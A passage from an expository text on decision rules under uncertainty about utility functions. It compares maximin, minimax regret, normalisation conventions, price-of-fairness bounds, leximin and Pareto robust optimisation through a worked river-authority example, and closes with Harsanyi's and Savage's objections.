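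Maximin can choose differently depending on whether each function's weights are scaled so that they add up to 1 or so that their squares do. Suppose function P counts only the first of two criteria and function Q counts both equally. One option scores 6 and 4 on the criteria, and another scores 5.5 on both. If the weights add up to 1, Q gives the first option 5, so maximin prefers the second, which scores 5.5 under both functions. If the squares add up to 1, each of Q's weights is about 0.71 instead of 0.5. Q then gives the first option about 7.1, so that option's lowest score is P's 6. The second option's lowest score is still 5.5, so maximin prefers the first.

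### When a cautious rule ignores risk

Range normalisation is also standard in preference robust optimisation, which takes the worst case over all utility functions consistent with a person's answers. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) gives every function the value 0 at the bottom of the range of outcomes and 1 at the top, and *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* fixes the same two points. The 2021 paper notes that this does not affect the preferences. That is correct for each function separately, but the method compares scores from different functions, and these depend on which points are fixed.

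The choice of points matters a great deal when the family is broad. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, Armbruster and Delage allow the family to be defined by general traits such as risk aversion, as well as by a person's choices between lotteries. Suppose the adviser knows only that a person is risk-averse, and so includes every concave utility function for money between $0 and $100. All of them equal 0 at $0 and 1 at $100. A concave function never falls below the straight line between two points on its graph, so

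u(x) ≥ x/100 for every sum x from $0 to $100.

The straight line is one of the functions in the family, and it gives every gamble its lowest expected utility. Maximin therefore ranks gambles by expected money alone. The adviser has assumed that the person dislikes risk and has applied a rule meant to be cautious, yet the rule makes the same choices as someone indifferent to risk. For example, it picks a 51 per cent chance of $100 over a sure $50, because the gamble's lowest expected utility is 0.51 and the sure amount's is 0.50.

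Fixing different points can reverse this result. Suppose every function equals 0 at $0 and 1 at $50. The functions represent the same preferences as before, but the utility of $100 now ranges from 1 (if the second $50 adds nothing) to 2 (if it adds as much as the first). The sure $50 scores 1 under every function, while the gamble's lowest score is 0.51. The rule now selects the $50, and would even if the chance of winning $100 were 99 per cent.

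One way to avoid choosing the points is to compare certainty equivalents, the sure sums that are as good as each gamble. These are all in dollars, and changing a function's zero or unit doesn't affect them. Armbruster and Delage also formulate this version, but it goes to the opposite extreme when the family includes every risk-averse function. Some of these functions rise steeply over the first few cents and are flat after that. A person with such preferences would value a 99 per cent chance of $100 at less than a cent or two, and with even steeper functions the value approaches zero. This version therefore ranks a sure dollar above the gamble.

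Certainty equivalents solve the problem of scale, but the family of utility functions is still so large that it includes functions under which a person would give up almost anything to avoid a small risk. More answers from the person, or a limit on how risk-averse the functions may be, would remove the most extreme cases.

### Minimax regret

The last row of the table measures each function from the top. A function's regret is its best achievable expected score minus the score it gets, and minimax regret picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. If the crew spent all 12 months on one function, A could reach 60, B could reach 30 and C could reach 12. The regrets are therefore

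A: 48 − 4a, B: 24 − 2b, C: 12 − c.

Before any work, wildlife has the largest regret. The crew spends six months on it, which lowers its regret from 48 to 24, level with the harvest. It then spends two more months on wildlife and four on the harvest, which lowers both regrets to 16. C's regret is only 12, so minimax regret gives it no time because there is little to gain from working on it. Under the original scores, C received most of the effort because its score was low and hard to raise.

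Minimax regret is maximin with each function's zero moved to its own best achievable score, so a constant added to a function cancels out. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as a reason planners use it. They consider one measure of cost across several scenarios. If every decision is expensive in one scenario, the plain worst-case rule chooses whatever is least bad there, even if the decisions differ very little in that scenario and a lot in the others. For example, a planner's decision about how much electricity capacity Britain needs could depend on the cost of hydrogen pipes for home heating, which the choice of capacity does not affect.

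Anderson and Zachary also compare the two rules on random problems with three decisions and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost independently between 0 and 1. The average cost is 0.343 under the plain worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret, about 4 per cent less. Both scenarios draw their costs from the same range, so this test does not include the case where minimax regret should help most, in which one scenario is expensive whatever the planner does.

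The unit still matters, because the rule compares a point lost under one function with a point lost under another. If the authority counted wildlife in units four times as large, A's regret would be 12 − a and the best plan would be (2.4, 7.2, 2.4). Scaling each function from 0 to 1 removes the dependence on units, but then every regret is 1 minus the function's score, so minimax regret gives the same plan as maximin, (4, 4, 4).

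Regret is easiest to defend when the utilities share a common unit. *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation* (Boutilier, Das and colleagues, 2012) describes a data centre whose central program divides computing resources among several workload managers. Each manager's utility is its expected revenue, but calculating it for even one level of resources takes a lot of computation, so the central program has only a few points on each curve. It picks the division with the smallest maximum regret across all sets of curves that fit those points. This maximum regret is the most revenue the company could be losing because the curves are only partly known. If it is too high, the program requests more points. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that adding the managers' utilities assumes a common measure, which they think is generally acceptable when all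 the managers work for one organisation. Conservationists and farmers may have no such measure.

A chooser who expects others to compare the result with what was possible also has a reason to use regret. The TU Delft lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) recommend regret for elected officials who may have to justify a decision afterwards, and Wald's rule for people in charge of health, security or safety.

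### Options that nobody picks

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice even if nobody picks the new option. Suppose the authority could send the river through a concrete channel. This would raise flood safety to 40 and leave the harvest at 6, but wildlife would fall to −200. The channel has a regret of 260 under A, so the authority rejects it. But the best achievable score for C is now 40 instead of 12, which raises the regret under C to 40 − c for every other plan. The smallest possible maximum regret is now 32, and the crew can reach it only with (4, 0, 8). The crew now spends eight months on flood defences instead of none, and stops working on the harvest.

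If the channel raised flood safety to 60, the crew would spend all 12 months on flood defences. Anderson and Zachary prove a general result of this kind for a finite set of decisions. If a decision is the single best one in at least one scenario, adding a new option can make that decision the minimax-regret choice. The new option must be extremely good in that scenario and bad in the others, like the channel.

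Range normalisation has the same weakness because it also uses the best achievable scores. *Maximin Safety* (2015) proposes a rule that instead measures from the worst available score in each state. For the valley's functions, the zeros under this rule are 12, 6 and 0 until the engineer makes the proposal. A's zero then falls to −200.

| Rule | Months on A, B, C without the channel | With the channel |
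|---|---|---|
| Maximin on the original scores | 0, 2, 10 | 0, 2, 10 |
| Maximin with zero at no effort | 1.7, 3.4, 6.9 | 1.7, 3.4, 6.9 |
| Maximin with each range scaled from 0 to 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 2.25, 2.25, 7.5 |
| Maximin from the worst available score | 1.7, 3.4, 6.9 | 0, 4, 8 |
| Minimax regret | 8, 4, 0 | 4, 0, 8 |

The first two rules keep the same zeros and units whatever options are available, so an option that nobody picks cannot affect them.

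This matters in practice because the options often come from people with an interest in the result. Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret each year to help decide which electricity network reinforcements to build. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three possible projects, X, Y and Z, whose costs and benefits are additive. When all three are available, the rule selects only Y. If Z is withdrawn, it selects X and Y. Z affects the choice without being selected because, in one scenario, the best possible result is to build Y and Z together, which raises the regret of building X and Y from 1 to 3. A firm could therefore block a rival's project by proposing one that has no chance of being selected.

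Removing an option can have a similar effect. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player who minimises regret is indifferent between three of her four actions. When one of those three is removed, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other, so no single ranking of the actions can describe both choices.

Even comparing plans two at a time can lead in a circle. Suppose three plans score (0, 1, 2), (2, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0) under A, B and C. If only the first two are available, the second beats the first, because its regret is at most 1 under any function, while the first has a regret of 2 under A. By the same reasoning, the third beats the second and the first beats the third.

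Adding an option that is never the single best under any function does not change the best achievable scores, so the regrets of the other options stay the same. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a condition of this kind to characterise a version of minimax regret. The condition also rules out the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior version of one product makes people more likely to buy the better version. An authority worried about manipulation could therefore focus on checking whether proposals that score higher than every existing option under some function are serious. It could also measure regret from the median option instead of the best one, which Anderson and Zachary find less open to manipulation because a single extreme proposal has less influence on the median.

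Replacing the maximum regret with another summary of the regrets removes the problem only if the new rule amounts to averaging. Anderson and Zachary consider every rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets. They show that, with at least three options, such a rule's comparison of two options can be independent of the other options' scores only if the rule is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some fixed probabilities. For a family of utility functions, those probabilities would be fixed weights on the functions.

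Choosing between maximin and minimax regret thus means giving up one of two conditions. The first is that adding a constant to one function should not change the choice, and the second is that adding an option should not change the choice unless the new option is chosen. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares decision rules by axioms of this sort. According to lecture slides from TU Delft, Wald's maximin breaks the first condition and minimax regret breaks the second. The slides treat the second as more important and favour the plain average, which satisfies both. However, listing the same function twice can change which option the average selects.

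## How much value is lost on the functions doing well

On the original scores, the crew's maximin plan of (0, 2, 10) months gives 12 for wildlife, 10 for the harvest and 10 for flood safety, a total of 32. Spending all 12 months on wildlife would give (60, 6, 0), for the highest possible total of 66. The maximin total is therefore 34 points, or 52 per cent, lower.

Most of the loss comes from the flood defences. Moving the crew from C to A for a month lowers C by 1 and raises A by 4, a net gain of 3 points. Moving it from B to A for a month brings a net gain of 2. The ten months on flood defences therefore account for 30 of the 34 points lost, and the two months on the harvest account for the other 4.

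In exchange, the lowest score rises from 0 to 10. Each of the first 6 points lowers the total by 3. Beyond 6, the crew has to raise the harvest as well, and each extra point lowers the total by 4.

All of this assumes that it makes sense to add a point for wildlife to a point for flood safety. Maximin assumes less, because it only requires knowing which score is lowest. Suppose the result of every plan is certain, and the authority replaces each score with its square root. The order of any two scores stays the same, so maximin still picks (0, 2, 10), but the total is now only 13 per cent below the best possible one. The figure of 52 per cent can therefore be dismissed by someone who accepts comparisons of level but sees no meaning in the sum, though not by someone who uses the averaging rule, which already adds the scores.

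The percentage also depends on where each function's zero is set. The three functions total 18 before the crew does any work. If we count only what the work adds, maximin gains 14 of a possible 48 points, or 29 per cent.

### How the loss depends on the returns

The head starts complicate this figure, so set every function to zero at no effort, as in the baseline convention. Suppose function i has a constant return r_i, there are n functions, and the budget is T. Raising all the functions to a common level L takes L/r_i units of effort for each, so maximin reaches

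L = T / (sum of 1/r_i).

The total gain is n times this. The best total gain is T times the largest return, because the averager puts everything into that function. Dividing one by the other gives

share of the best gain = [ n / (sum of 1/r_i) ] / r_max.

The expression in square brackets is the harmonic mean of the returns. For returns of 4, 2 and 1 it is 3/1.75, or about 1.71, and dividing by 4 gives 43 per cent. This matches the crew's plan under the baseline convention, which raises each function by about 6.9 points, for a total of 20.6 out of 48. The budget cancels out, so a richer authority loses the same share.

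A harmonic mean stays close to the smallest numbers that go into it, so if C's return were 0.1 instead of 1, the share would fall to 7 per cent. The share also falls when the best opportunity improves. If a new method made work on wildlife ten times as productive, the best total gain would rise from 48 to 480, but the gain under maximin would rise only from 20.6 to 23.6. The crew would need less time to bring wildlife level with the others, and would put most of the time saved into flood defences.

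Constant returns make the comparison especially unfavourable to maximin, because the averager never has a reason to stop working on A. Suppose instead that x months of work on a function raise it by 4√x for the first, 2√x for the second and √x for the third. The two rules then divide the 12 months as follows.

| Rule | Months on A, B, C | Gains | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0.6, 2.3, 9.1 | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 9.1 |
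| Highest sum | 9.1, 2.3, 0.6 | 12.1, 3.0, 0.8 | 15.9 |

Maximin now achieves 57 per cent of the best gain. For square-root returns, this share is n / √((Σr_i²)(Σ1/r_i²)), which here is 3/5.25. The loss is smaller than before because later months on wildlife add little, so the averager gives up less by also working on the other functions.

However, the loss does not keep shrinking as returns diminish faster. With fourth roots instead of square roots, the share kept falls back to 53 per cent. A small amount of work then gives a function most of what it will ever gain, but under maximin the crew stops working on wildlife as soon as wildlife is level with flood safety.

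### When nothing is lost

If all the returns are equal and every function starts from zero, maximin loses nothing, because every way of spending the whole budget gives the same total. It also loses nothing if the lowest function is the easiest to raise and the budget is too small to bring it level with the next. If flood safety had a return of 4 and wildlife a return of 1, a crew with one month would work on flood defences under either rule.

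More generally, when the minimax theorem applies and the implied weights are equal for all the functions, the maximin plan also has the highest plain sum. The crew's implied weights, (0, 1/3, 2/3), are far from equal.

*The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) cites a result by Chakrabarty and colleagues that maximin need not lower the total score when the achievable scores form a set called a polymatroid. In such a set, the only limits are caps on the combined score of each group of functions, and the amount a function adds to a group's cap never increases as the group grows. For example, suppose three functions share 12 points and none can take more than 5. Every division that wastes nothing adds up to 12, so the choice between maximin and the sum doesn't affect the total. Bertsimas and colleagues consider the polymatroid condition too restrictive to cover many practical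 problems.

### The price of fairness

Bertsimas and colleagues study a central decision maker who divides resources among several parties, each with its own utility. In air traffic control, one of their examples, researchers have proposed many schedules that would minimise the total cost of delays, but most remain unused, apparently because some airlines would be worse off than they are now. They define the price of fairness as the share of the highest possible total utility that is lost under a fair allocation. The mathematics is the same whether the utilities belong to several parties or to one chooser with several functions.

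Their main theorem covers n parties who could each reach the same maximum utility. Utilities are never negative, and the set of achievable combinations is convex, closed and bounded. Max-min fairness, which is maximin with a rule for breaking ties, then gives up at most

1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

of the best total. The paper also shows that for every n there is a problem with exactly this loss, so no lower limit is possible under these conditions.

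| Number of parties | Largest loss under max-min fairness | Largest loss under proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 7% |
| 3 | 25% | 17% |
| 5 | 44% | 30% |
| 10 | 67% | 47% |

Proportional fairness picks the allocation with the highest product of utilities. The figures for it come from a sharper formula in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023), which lowers the limit on the value lost with two parties from 8.6 per cent to 6.7 per cent.

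The proof for max-min fairness is short. Scale the utilities so that each party's maximum is 1, and let φ be the highest level that all n parties can reach together. The fair total is then at least nφ. An upper limit on the best total follows in three steps:

1. Under the implied weights, no allocation has a weighted average above φ.
2. Each party could reach 1 if the others received nothing. That allocation's weighted average is at least the party's own weight, so no weight is larger than φ.
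3. Take the allocation with the highest total, and call the gap between a party's utility and 1 its shortfall. By step 1, the weighted average of the shortfalls is at least 1 − φ. Since no weight exceeds φ, the shortfalls add up to at least (1 − φ)/φ.

The best total is therefore at most n − (1 − φ)/φ. Dividing nφ by this bound gives the smallest share of the best total that the fair allocation can keep. This share is lowest when φ = 2/(n + 1), where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

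With three functions, the worst case has φ = 1/2. Suppose wildlife and the harvest each reach their maximum of 1 after six months of work and gain nothing from further work, while flood safety needs all 12 months to reach 1. Under maximin, the crew spends three months each on wildlife and the harvest and six on flood safety, which brings each function to 1/2, for a total of 1.5. Spending six months each on wildlife and the harvest and none on flood safety gives a total of 2, so maximin loses 25 per cent. Bertsimas and colleagues reach the same figures with a communication network of two links, where one user needs the first link, another the second, and a third both. The network carries 1.5 units of traffic when each user gets half the capacity, and 2 when the third user is shut out.

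The limit holds only if the set of achievable utilities is convex. Bertsimas and colleagues describe two parties who can either split a resource, which gives each a small utility ε, or give it all to one of them, which gives utilities of 1 and 0. Max-min fairness picks the split and loses 1 − 2ε of the total, or 98 per cent if ε is 0.01. Tossing a coin for the whole resource would remove the loss by giving each party an expected utility of 1/2. Randomising between the wildlife and harvest plans beat the compromise in the same way.

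#### When the maximum scores differ

The theorem's other main condition is that the parties have equal maximum utilities. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* accepts this condition where utilities only represent preferences, because one can then rescale them freely. The condition does not hold where the units have their own meaning, such as minutes of delay or years of life gained from a transplant.

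In that case, both papers scale each party's utility to run from 0 to 1 before defining the fair allocation. They then measure the loss by adding up the original utilities. For the river authority, the scaling gives the plan (4, 4, 4), which adds 16 points to wildlife, 8 to the harvest and 4 to flood safety. The total is 28 out of a possible 48, a loss of 42 per cent.

Bertsimas and colleagues' limit for unequal maximums multiplies 4n/(n + 1)² by the average maximum divided by the largest. With maximums of 48, 24 and 12, it allows a loss of up to 56 per cent. The later paper finds the exact limit. For three parties with maximums L1 > L2 ≥ L3, where L1 is at most three times L2, it is

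1 − 4·L2·(L1 + L2 + L3) / (L1 + 3·L2)².

This comes to 44 per cent for the authority, so the crew's actual loss of 42 per cent is close to the largest possible in any problem with these maximums.

The loss can be largest when one party's maximum is far above the others'. The limit then approaches 1 − 1/n, or 67 per cent for three parties, compared with 75 per cent under the older formula. The loss can't exceed this limit because the scaled rule always gives each party, including the one with the most to gain, at least 1/n of its own maximum.

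Maximin on unscaled scores has no such protection. The formula for constant returns shows that a single function with a low enough return can bring the share of the best gain as close to zero as you like.

### A function that hardly responds to effort

Suppose the authority adds a fourth function, D, for the recovery of a damaged peat bog upstream, with

D = −5 + 0.1d

after d months of work. D has the lowest score before any work. Twelve months on the bog would raise it only to −3.8, which is still below flood safety's 0, so maximin puts the whole crew on the bog for the whole year.

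The bog gains 1.2 points. Without D in the family, the same 12 months would have raised the harvest by 4 points and flood safety by 10. The other functions would get nothing until the budget exceeded the 50 months needed to bring D to 0. The economist Kenneth Arrow raised a similar objection about costly medical care that barely helps the sickest patients.

The choice of zero and unit greatly affects how much effort goes to the bog. The last column of the table gives the total gain as a share of 48, which is still the highest possible total.

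| Convention | Months on A, B, C, D | Scores | Share of best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0, 0, 0, 12 | 12, 6, 0, −3.8 | 2.5% |
| Zero at no effort | 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 10.2 | 13.0, 7.0, 1.0, −4.0 | 8.5% |
| Scaled from 0 to 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 24, 12, 3, −4.7 | 44% |
| Minimax regret | 8, 4, 0, 0 | 44, 14, 0, −5 | 83% |

Setting each function's zero at its baseline removes D's low starting point, but the bog still takes 85 per cent of the crew's time because it is hard to improve. Scaling limits the bog's share to a quarter, though that is a lot of effort for a gain of 0.3 points. Minimax regret gives the bog no time, because the authority can never lose more than 1.2 points on it, but it gives flood safety none either.

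Whether the first row is a mistake depends on what the scores mean. If −5 marks a disaster worse than anything the other functions measure, spending the year on a slight improvement may be defensible. It is much harder to defend if D is low only because of where an adviser happened to put its zero.

### Functions that prevent any action

If the bog is beyond repair, D stays at −5 whatever the crew does. Every plan then has a lowest score of −5, so maximin ranks them all equally, whether the crew protects the town, works on the harvest or goes home.

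Setting D to zero at the baseline does not help. D then scores 0 under every plan, and no plan that only adds work can bring another function below 0, so the lowest score is always 0. Scaling D by its range would require dividing by zero. Minimax regret can handle this case because the regret for a function that never changes is always 0.

Two functions that move in opposite directions with the water level, as in the earlier example, can be more obstructive because they can make maximin reject a useful plan outright. Suppose that when the river rises by v centimetres, the boat owners' function scores v and a campsite's scores −v. The lower score is then −|v|.

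Without any work, the scores for wildlife, the harvest and flood safety are 12, 6 and 0, and both of the new functions score 0. Suppose a plan would raise the harvest and flood safety scores to 10 each but also raise the river by a centimetre. The campsite's score would fall to −1, so maximin ranks doing nothing above the plan. It would do so even if the plan added a thousand points to each of the three original functions.

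The two functions need not be exact opposites. If the campsite's function fell by only a tenth of a point per centimetre, the plan's lowest score would be −0.1, and maximin would still reject it. Maximin rejects the plan because any change in the level brings one of the two functions below the minimum the authority can get by doing nothing.

Randomising produces an odd exception, because a fair coin toss between raising the river by a metre and lowering it by a metre has an expected score of 0 under both functions. Maximin over expected scores therefore treats the toss as harmless, provided it does not lower the other functions' expected scores, but rejects a guaranteed rise of one centimetre.

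The pair has this effect only while its scores are at or near the bottom. If the authority added 20 points to both functions, the plan that raises the river by a centimetre would score 21 and 19 under them, and its lowest score would be 10, under another function. But the authority can't make this adjustment if it sets every function to zero at the baseline. That convention in effect protects each function by ruling out any change that would lower its score below the baseline.

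Minimax regret gives no special weight to today's level. Suppose the river could fall by 50 centimetres or rise by 150. If the authority considers only the boat owners and the campsite, the largest regret is smallest at the midpoint of that range, so it would raise the river by 50 centimetres. This avoids the deadlock, but the answer now depends on how far the river could fall or rise.

The problem is most serious for a chooser who tries to be cautious by including every goal that anyone might hold. Such a family contains the negative of each of its functions, so no option can have a lowest score above 0, and any option that scores above or below 0 under some function has a lowest score below 0. A usable family has to leave some functions out, and maximin provides no way to choose which.

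### Breaking ties

When several plans share the highest minimum, some can be wasteful. In the earlier example where flood safety could not rise above 4, sending the crew home after four months gives (12, 6, 4). Spending the other eight months on wildlife gives (44, 6, 4), which is better under A and no worse under B or C.

When two plans tie on their lowest score, leximin compares their second-lowest scores, then their third-lowest, and so on until the scores differ. The plan with the higher score at that point wins. A plan that is better under some function and worse under none always wins this comparison, so leximin never picks a plan that could be improved under one function at no loss to the others.

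For the crew, this is like filling the water tank again with column C closed. After the four months on flood defences, the harvest is the next lowest at 6, so the crew spends three months raising it to 12, level with wildlife. The crew then divides the last five months so that both rise together to 18.7.

Pareto robust optimisation has a weaker requirement. In *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, Iancu and Trichakis (2014) call a worst-case optimal solution Pareto robustly optimal if no other solution does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Applied to functions instead of scenarios, this condition rules out sending the crew home but allows any plan that uses all eight months. Iancu and Trichakis show that standard robust methods for linear problems can return a solution that fails this condition. They also give methods for checking a solution or finding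 a better one, which require solving problems no more complex than the original. In experiments on investment portfolios, inventories and project management, they find a significant potential benefit over the standard methods.

The authority can find such a plan in two steps. It first calculates the highest possible minimum, which is 4 here. Then, among the plans that reach that minimum, it picks one with the highest weighted average of all the functions, giving every function a positive weight. If another plan were better under one function and worse under none, it would also reach the minimum and have a higher weighted average, so the authority would have picked it instead.

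| Choice among the tied plans | Months on A, B, C | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the crew home | 0, 0, 4 | 12, 6, 4 | 22 |
| Leximin | 1.7, 6.3, 4 | 18.7, 18.7, 4 | 41.3 |
| Highest average, equal weights | 8, 0, 4 | 44, 6, 4 | 54 |
| Highest average, triple weight on B | 0, 8, 4 | 12, 22, 4 | 38 |

The last three plans are all Pareto robustly optimal, so the authority still needs a way to choose between them. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* notes that the set of Pareto-optimal options is typically large and so gives only imperfect guidance. Leximin picks one plan here, but it applies the logic of the minimum again at each stage. To raise the second-lowest score, it chooses a plan whose total is 12.7 points lower than the equal-weight plan's.

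Adelhütte, Biefel and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto Robust Optimization on Euclidean Vector Spaces*, extend the approach to a wider class of problems. In one example, a logistics company can afford to build five hubs, and the rewards for one particular pair are uncertain. Any five hubs earn at least 25 in the worst case, so a purely worst-case method could pick any set of five. A set that includes the uncertain pair never earns less than the others and can earn up to 30.

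The Pareto condition can fail to rule out waste if the chooser can adapt later. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) gives the example of a radiotherapy patient who receives two doses, each between 20 and 40 units. Two parts of the tumour each need a total dose between 50 and 60 units, and doctors learn the exact needs only after the first dose. Some of the radiation reaches healthy tissue, so the doctors want the total to be as low as possible.

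If the doctors had to fix both doses in advance, they would choose a total of 60 to be safe, and any first dose between 20 and 40 would be Pareto robustly optimal. But the second dose can depend on the measurements. If the tumour turns out to need only 55, the doctors can stop at 55 after a first dose of 25, but after a first dose of 40 they must give at least 60 in total. A first dose of at most 30 never forces them to give more than the tumour needs. An authority that expects to learn more about which function is right should therefore apply the Pareto condition to whole policies, including what it will do after each finding.

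These tie-breaking rules also help when the bog is beyond repair. All plans score −5 under D, so leximin compares them on the other three functions and returns the original plan of (0, 2, 10) months. Pareto robust optimisation at least rules out sending the crew home. With the boat owners and the campsite, the rules help only when a plan leaves the water level unchanged. Such a plan ties with doing nothing at a minimum of 0, and leximin picks it if it improves the other functions. A plan that changes the level by even a centimetre has a lower minimum than doing nothing, so the tie-breaking rules don't apply.

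There is also no tie when the bog responds slightly to effort. Spending all 12 months on it is the only plan that brings D to −3.8, so it is also the leximin plan and the only Pareto robustly optimal one. The original example, with its loss of 34 points, has no tie either, since (0, 2, 10) is the only plan with a minimum of 10.

Leximin can therefore switch abruptly between plans. If the bog's return is exactly zero, the bog gets none of the crew's time. If the return is 0.001, the bog gets all 12 months and rises from −5 to −4.988. How the authority spends its whole budget depends on whether an adviser estimates a tiny effect or none. To avoid this, the authority needs a rule that accepts a slightly lower minimum in exchange for large gains elsewhere, such as maximising a blend of the minimum and the average, or setting a floor that counts as enough for each function.

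## The objection that the rule ignores how likely each function is to be right

Suppose the river authority has a single goal, and the functions A, B and C are guesses about what it is, exactly one of which is right. The authority has some idea of the probabilities, P(A), P(B) and P(C), and has set each function's zero and unit so that a point means the same under all three.

Moving the crew from flood defences to wildlife for a month adds 4 points if A is right and costs 1 point if C is right. On average, the move pays whenever

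4 × P(A) > P(C).

Maximin gives the same plan however likely each function is to be right. Suppose the authority is 90 per cent sure of A and gives B and C 5 per cent each. The maximin plan of (0, 2, 10) months then has an expected score of 11.8, while spending the whole year on wildlife has an expected score of 54.3. By choosing the maximin plan, the authority would give up more than three quarters of the expected score it could have had, to insure against a 10 per cent chance that B or C is right. The plan's implied weights are (0, 1/3, 2/3), which give no weight to A, the function the authority believes in most.

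The problem is worse with the damaged peat bog. Maximin assigned all 12 months of the crew's time to the bog, which raised its function, D = −5 + 0.1d, by 1.2 points. Suppose the authority gives D one chance in a thousand of being right, and B and C 30 per cent each. Moving the crew from the plan (0, 2, 10) to the bog then adds an average of 0.0012 points through D and subtracts an average of 4.2 through B and C. Maximin still selects this move, although the expected loss is 3,500 times the expected gain.

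In *Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) describes a paper napkin manufacturer with a similar problem. The manufacturer must decide how much to spend on checking the quality of his napkins without knowing how the public will react to different levels of quality. If he can't study the public, a worst-case rule applied strictly would require him to stop making napkins. Savage proposes using personal judgements of probability for the public's reaction and keeping the worst-case rule, if at all, for the quality of the napkins.

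### Harsanyi's flight

The best-known example of this objection is in the economist John Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). Someone who lives in New York has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. He would have to fly to Chicago to take the job there, with a tiny chance that the plane will crash. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death. Under maximin, he must therefore stay, however safe the flight and however much he prefers the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, he could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

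Harsanyi attributes the problem to a lack of continuity. As the chance of a crash shrinks towards zero, its influence on the choice should shrink too, but under maximin the crash determines the choice until its probability is exactly zero. According to Harsanyi, maximin and related rules were the prevailing answer to choice under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, and became less popular as people noticed examples like these.

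His traveller ranks options by their worst outcome, whereas maximin over a family ranks them by their lowest expected score. Suppose the poor job scores 2, the good job 10 and death −10,000, and the chance of a crash is one in a million. The Chicago job then has an expected score of 9.99. If every function in the family roughly agrees with these numbers, maximin over the family favours the Chicago job, because the expected scores already account for the small probability of a crash.

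The objection also applies when the unlikely thing is a utility function. Suppose the traveller gives a one-in-a-million chance to a moral view on which flying is wrong, and this view scores the Chicago job 1 and the New York job 2. Maximin over the family now keeps him in New York. The rule therefore lets a one-in-a-million moral view determine the choice, although it gives almost no weight to a one-in-a-million crash. Anyone who uses the rule needs a reason to treat doubts about values so differently from doubts about facts, especially as the two are often hard to separate. For example, whether a wetland is worth protecting may depend on both facts and values.

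### Savage's ladder

Savage's main example is about evidence. A person is about to use a ladder when he realises it may be defective. If he throws it away and buys a new one, he loses 1 unit of utility whether or not the old one was sound. If he uses it, he gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 through injury if it is not. Under Wald's rule, he should buy a new ladder, because that limits his loss to 1.

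This is merely cautious so far. But now suppose he can test the ladder for free, and the test gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time. If he uses the ladder whenever it passes, his expected payoff when the ladder is defective is

0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −1.09,

which is lower than −1. Wald's rule therefore still tells him to buy a new one, whatever the test shows. Someone who thought the ladder had a 10 per cent chance of being defective, and who maximised expected utility, would follow the test and expect to gain about 0.77. Savage calls the rule in this form "utterly untenable for statistics", because no observation short of certainty could change the person's behaviour.

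The bog has the same effect on the authority. Suppose a study could determine with 99.9 per cent reliability whether D is the right function. If the authority used the study to choose between the bog and the other work, D's expected score when D is right would fall slightly below −3.8. The crew would therefore spend the year on the bog even if the study found that D was almost certainly not the right function.

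Critics often call Wald's rule ultrapessimistic, and some say it assumes that nature is out to harm the chooser. Savage thinks the charge fits the rule only when people apply it to payoffs, as Wald did. He prefers to apply it to what he calls loss, which is regret as defined earlier. Buying a new ladder has a regret of 2 if the old one is sound, and using the old one has a regret of 9 if it is defective. Following the test reduces the largest expected regret to 0.09, so a person who minimises regret takes the test into account.

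Regret still takes no account of likelihood, as Savage shows with an example. Suppose you are offered an even-money bet of five dollars that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, you should toss a fair coin to decide whether to accept. Savage, whose book first appeared in the 1950s, expects his readers to consider betting against obsolescence a very sound investment.

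In another of Savage's examples, the minimax rule gains very little and loses much more. A statistician observes 100,000 tosses of a coin and estimates its chance of heads, and the loss is the square of the error. The usual estimate is the share of heads observed. The minimax estimate, which minimises the largest expected loss, pulls this share very slightly towards one half. The usual estimate's expected loss is about 0.6 per cent higher than the minimax estimate's when the true chance is one half, but about 3 per cent lower when the true chance is 0.6. When the coin always lands heads, the usual estimate's expected loss is zero. Savage calculates that anyone who gives less than an 84 per cent probability to the chance lying between 0.4 and 0.6 will prefer the usual estimate. He concludes that the minimax rule is at best a rule of thumb.

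### Information that the authority would pay to avoid

Ignoring free evidence is odd, and maximin can even give a chooser a reason to pay to avoid it. Suppose the authority has two utility functions, A and B, and two plans to choose between, and that wet and dry years are equally likely.

| Plan | A, wet year | A, dry year | B, wet year | B, dry year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
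| Steady | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the authority has to choose before it knows the weather, maximin picks the variable plan, which has an expected score of 5 under both functions, over the steady plan, which scores 3. If a perfect forecast arrives first, the authority switches to the steady plan whether the year will be wet or dry. In a wet year, the variable plan scores 8 under A and 2 under B, so its lowest score is 2, which is below the steady plan's 3. In a dry year, the variable plan's two scores are swapped, so its lowest score is still 2.

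The forecast thus lowers the guarantee from 5 to 3 whatever its content. An authority that foresees this would give up almost 2 points under each function to have the forecast arrive too late to use. It could also commit to the variable plan in advance, as it had to earlier to benefit from tossing a coin.

Someone who averages over the functions with fixed weights never has this problem. When free information arrives, they can keep the plan they would have chosen without it, and they switch only if another plan has a higher weighted average given what they have learned. So before the information arrives, they cannot expect to lose by it.

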